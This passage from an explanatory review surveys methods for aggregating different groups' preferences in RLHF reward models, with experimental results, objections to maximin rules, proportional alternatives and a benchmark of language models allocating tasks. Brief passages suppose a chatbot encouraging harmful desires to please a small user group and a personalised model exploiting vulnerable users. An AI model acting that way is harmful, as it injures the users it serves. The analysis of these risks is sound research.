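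Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that minimising the worst loss may be too cautious and may hurt average performance. They offer a version with a parameter that balances the worst loss against average performance, like the earlier blend of the mean and the maximum, but they leave open how to set it.

#### When the minority is very small

As with other separate models, a small group may supply too little data to train its own reward model. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that on film reviews, MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as the minority shrank. Their alternative learns shared features from everybody's judgements, and then learns only how much each group values each feature. The table gives the minority's average score, where higher is better.

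| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared features | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

If the developer knew the true rewards, maximising the lowest reward would give the minority 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths. Much of the harm to a small minority therefore comes from the developer not knowing what it wants, and the developer can't learn that by changing the aggregation statistic. In the maths task, the majority wanted short solutions and the minority wanted detailed ones. Sharing features helped when the minority was 10% or less, but separate models did better for larger minorities, perhaps because they had enough data of their own.

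#### Weights that adapt

Rewarding only the lowest score also wastes information from everyone else. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) keeps a running average of each group's score and gives lower-scoring groups more weight, but every group keeps some weight. If two groups have running averages of 0.8 and 0.7, they get weights of about 27% and 73%.

The researchers trained three models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, to match the survey answers of people in different countries. For all three, the adaptive rule led to higher scores than rewarding the minimum did, both for the worst-off country and on average. With Gemma-2-2B, for example, the adaptive rule scored 0.843 for the worst-off country and 0.861 on average. Compared with training on the average reward, the adaptive rule improved the worst-off group's score by up to 28%.

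The result resembles the earlier experiment in which training on a tilted loss helped even the worst task more than training on the maximum, but it didn't hold in every case. On a survey of American demographic groups, rewarding the minimum gave one model a better average (0.823 against 0.780) and another a slightly better worst-group score when ranking answers (0.294 against 0.285). Srewa and colleagues used another model's predictions of what each group would answer, and multiple-choice surveys are much simpler than conversation.

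#### Conflict between groups of equal size

A group can lose out even when all groups are the same size. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters, of whom 20 preferred concise replies, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. A single reward model predicted their choices correctly only 46.9% of the time. Sorting the raters into three clusters and fitting a model to each raised this to 67.9%. The difference between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

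Gopinadh and colleagues attribute the problem to a majority dominating two minorities, but each group had 20 raters, so a conflict over style seems a better explanation. The experiment also covers only the reward models. Even with three accurate reward models, a developer still has to decide which reply the chatbot should give when it can give only one.

### Whose feedback to collect

Human judgements are expensive, so developers often use an AI model to guess what people would prefer. The guesses are worse for some people than for others. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, ask how to spend a limited budget of real judgements. They give each person a score $U_i$ for how accurately the training labels represent them, and maximise:

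$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{(U_i+0.5)^{\rho}}{\rho}$$

A developer can use the weight $w_i$ to favour a group. Lower values of $\rho$ mean more inequality aversion, as with the power means of benefits. With $\rho=-5$, a small improvement for someone whose score is 77% counts about 1.6 times as much as the same improvement for someone at 87%. The method repeatedly collects the judgement with the largest estimated gain.

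The researchers tested this with synthetic people from several regions and a budget that covered 20% of the comparisons. For the African group, with $\rho=1$ and equal weights, the average score was 90.4%, compared with 85.5% with randomly chosen comparisons. The worst-represented tenth scored 87.5%, compared with 81.8%. Doubling the weight on a randomly chosen tenth of people raised that tenth's scores by nine to ten points across the four main datasets, but used more than a third of the budget.

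These choices had much less effect on the models that Ding and colleagues then trained. On the two datasets where they compared four settings of the weights and inequality aversion, the choice of setting changed each measure of how well the trained model predicted people's preferences by at most 0.13 percentage points. Using their method instead of random selection improved these measures by at least 0.37 points. Finding the comparisons that the AI model gets wrong therefore mattered more than deciding how much priority to give the worst-represented people.

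### Objections to maximising the lowest reward

#### Rewards have no common scale

Human choices reveal only differences in reward, so the zero point of each group's scale is arbitrary. Suppose the majority in the 80/20 example gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, while the minority gives A 0 and B 5. Each reply's lowest reward is 0. If we add 1 to both of the majority's rewards, the lowest becomes 0 for A and 1 for B, so B wins. If we add 1 to both of the minority's rewards instead, A wins. Neither change affects the choices the reward models predict.

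One reply is to measure how far each group falls short of its own favourite, which is the excess loss described earlier. The minority falls short by 5 under A and the majority by 1 under B, so B is better wherever the zero on each group's scale is set. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead measure each person's gain over a model that chooses at random. Srewa and colleagues score how closely the model matches each group's answers, from 0 to 1.

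These fixes settle the zero point but may not settle the unit. In a Bradley–Terry model, the size of a reward difference reflects how consistently people choose, so a group of hurried labellers with strong views could look the same as a group of careful labellers with weak ones.

#### Groups can misreport

If a developer adds up utilities, people gain by exaggerating. Suppose the minority really prefers B by 3, so that the total favours A by 0.8 to 0.6. The minority gets B by claiming a difference of 5.

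Maximising the lowest reward creates the opposite incentive, because a group gains by understating how much it values the reply it prefers. Suppose the majority values A at 1, the minority values B at 5, and each group values the other reply at zero. If the chatbot can vary its replies, the lowest average reward is highest when it gives A five times in six, because the majority needs five As to gain as much as the minority gains from one B. If the minority claims to value B at only 2, it gets B one time in three instead of one in six.

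Wojtowicz and colleagues identify rules that nobody can manipulate in these ways. Such a rule depends only on which side each person takes on each question, and joining a side never makes that side less likely to win. One example is drawing a person at random and following their favourite. Ordinary pooling is close to this random draw but can still be manipulated. If everyone in the 80% majority picked A every time instead of 73% of the time, A's share of the judgements would rise from 58.6% to 80.1%.

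The protection against manipulation comes from ignoring how strongly people feel. The researchers prove that following a random person's favourite can therefore yield an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total welfare, typically when a few people care intensely and most others mildly disagree. They found only limited welfare losses in real data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies. Paid labellers have little reason to misreport, so manipulation seems a bigger worry when a product learns from its own users.

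#### The lowest-reward group may want something harmful

In the earlier therapy example, a chatbot that couldn't tell users apart got the highest average approval by giving everyone sound advice. To maximise the lowest group's approval, it would have to encourage harmful desires half the time, because 2% of users approved of that. EM makes this more likely, because it forms groups from people's preferences and could easily put these users in a group of their own.

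A developer can rule out some replies before combining anyone's preferences. This is probably necessary, but somebody then has to decide which preferences don't count, and could use that power to dismiss a minority's reasonable wishes.

A welfare floor is a milder protection than maximising the minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise average welfare while requiring that nobody falls below a set level, such as what they would get from random choices. Among 2,387 people who had compared chatbot replies, both ordinary pooling and the model with the highest average welfare left some worse off than random choices would. Floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, mainly because a few people's floors were hard to meet. But a floor still measures welfare by people's stated preferences, so it would also protect a wish for harmful advice.

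### Proportional rules and personalisation

A proportional rule gives each group influence in line with its size. One such rule maximises the geometric mean of the groups' rewards, weighted by group size, with each group's reward measured relative to its less-preferred reply. In the 80/20 example, the chatbot then gives A 80% of the time. Multiplying all the minority's rewards by ten would scale the geometric mean equally for every mix of replies, so neither the unit nor exaggeration affects the result. The table compares this rule with the others.

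| Rule | How often the chatbot gives A |
|---|---|
| Highest total utility | 0% |
| Highest minimum, each group's rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 50% |
| Following a random labeller's choice | 59% |
| Proportional | 80% |
| Highest minimum, original units | 83% |
| Highest pooled reward | 100% |

Maximising the minimum in the original units leaves the minority worse off than the proportional rule does, even though it is meant to protect the worst-off. Proportional rules also limit the influence of people with harmful wishes. The 2% in the therapy example would get their way 2% of the time instead of half the time, but even 2% is too often.

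Following a randomly chosen person's favourite gives the same 80%. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a single model can reproduce the effects of this lottery exactly or as closely as a developer likes, so the developer doesn't need a separate model for each person. Varying the replies seems reasonable for matters of style, but it is harder to defend for allocating kidneys, as it was for approving loans.

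Personalisation avoids much of the conflict between people's preferences, as telling people apart did in the two-group example. Ramesh and colleagues' method is partly personalised, because the prompt names the group. But the developer has to learn each person's preferences, and a model can use that knowledge to exploit vulnerable users, as the therapy chatbot example showed. Personalisation also can't settle decisions that apply to everyone, such as which posts a website removes or who receives a scarce treatment.

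### When language models divide the benefits

Companies may also ask language models to make such decisions themselves. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models assign tasks, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models of varying ability. The researchers treated each task as a job opportunity that benefits whichever model gets it. Giving most tasks to the most capable recipients produced more correct answers for the cost, while spreading them out shared the benefits more equally.

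The benchmark has 63 sequences of 50 tasks. Its score is efficiency (the number of successes relative to cost) times one minus the Gini index of how many tasks each recipient received. The table compares some of the models with simple rules.

| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the task to whoever has had the fewest | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Choose among the most efficient recipients | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
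| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Choose at random | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Two of the simple rules beat every model, and choosing at random beat 15 of the 20. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models favour efficiency over equality. All 20 divided the tasks less equally than chance would, but none came close to the efficiency rule. Many may therefore simply have been poor at the task. The researchers kept only the three most recent rounds in a model's context, which would have made it harder to track who had received what.

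The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The results also depend on the score, which multiplies equality by efficiency and so sets a particular trade-off between them. On efficiency alone, the rule that treats recipients most equally would rank below nearly all the models. The models' choices were also easy to influence. Limiting the length of their output made the allocations less equal, while adding threats or temptations to the prompt made them more equal and less efficient.
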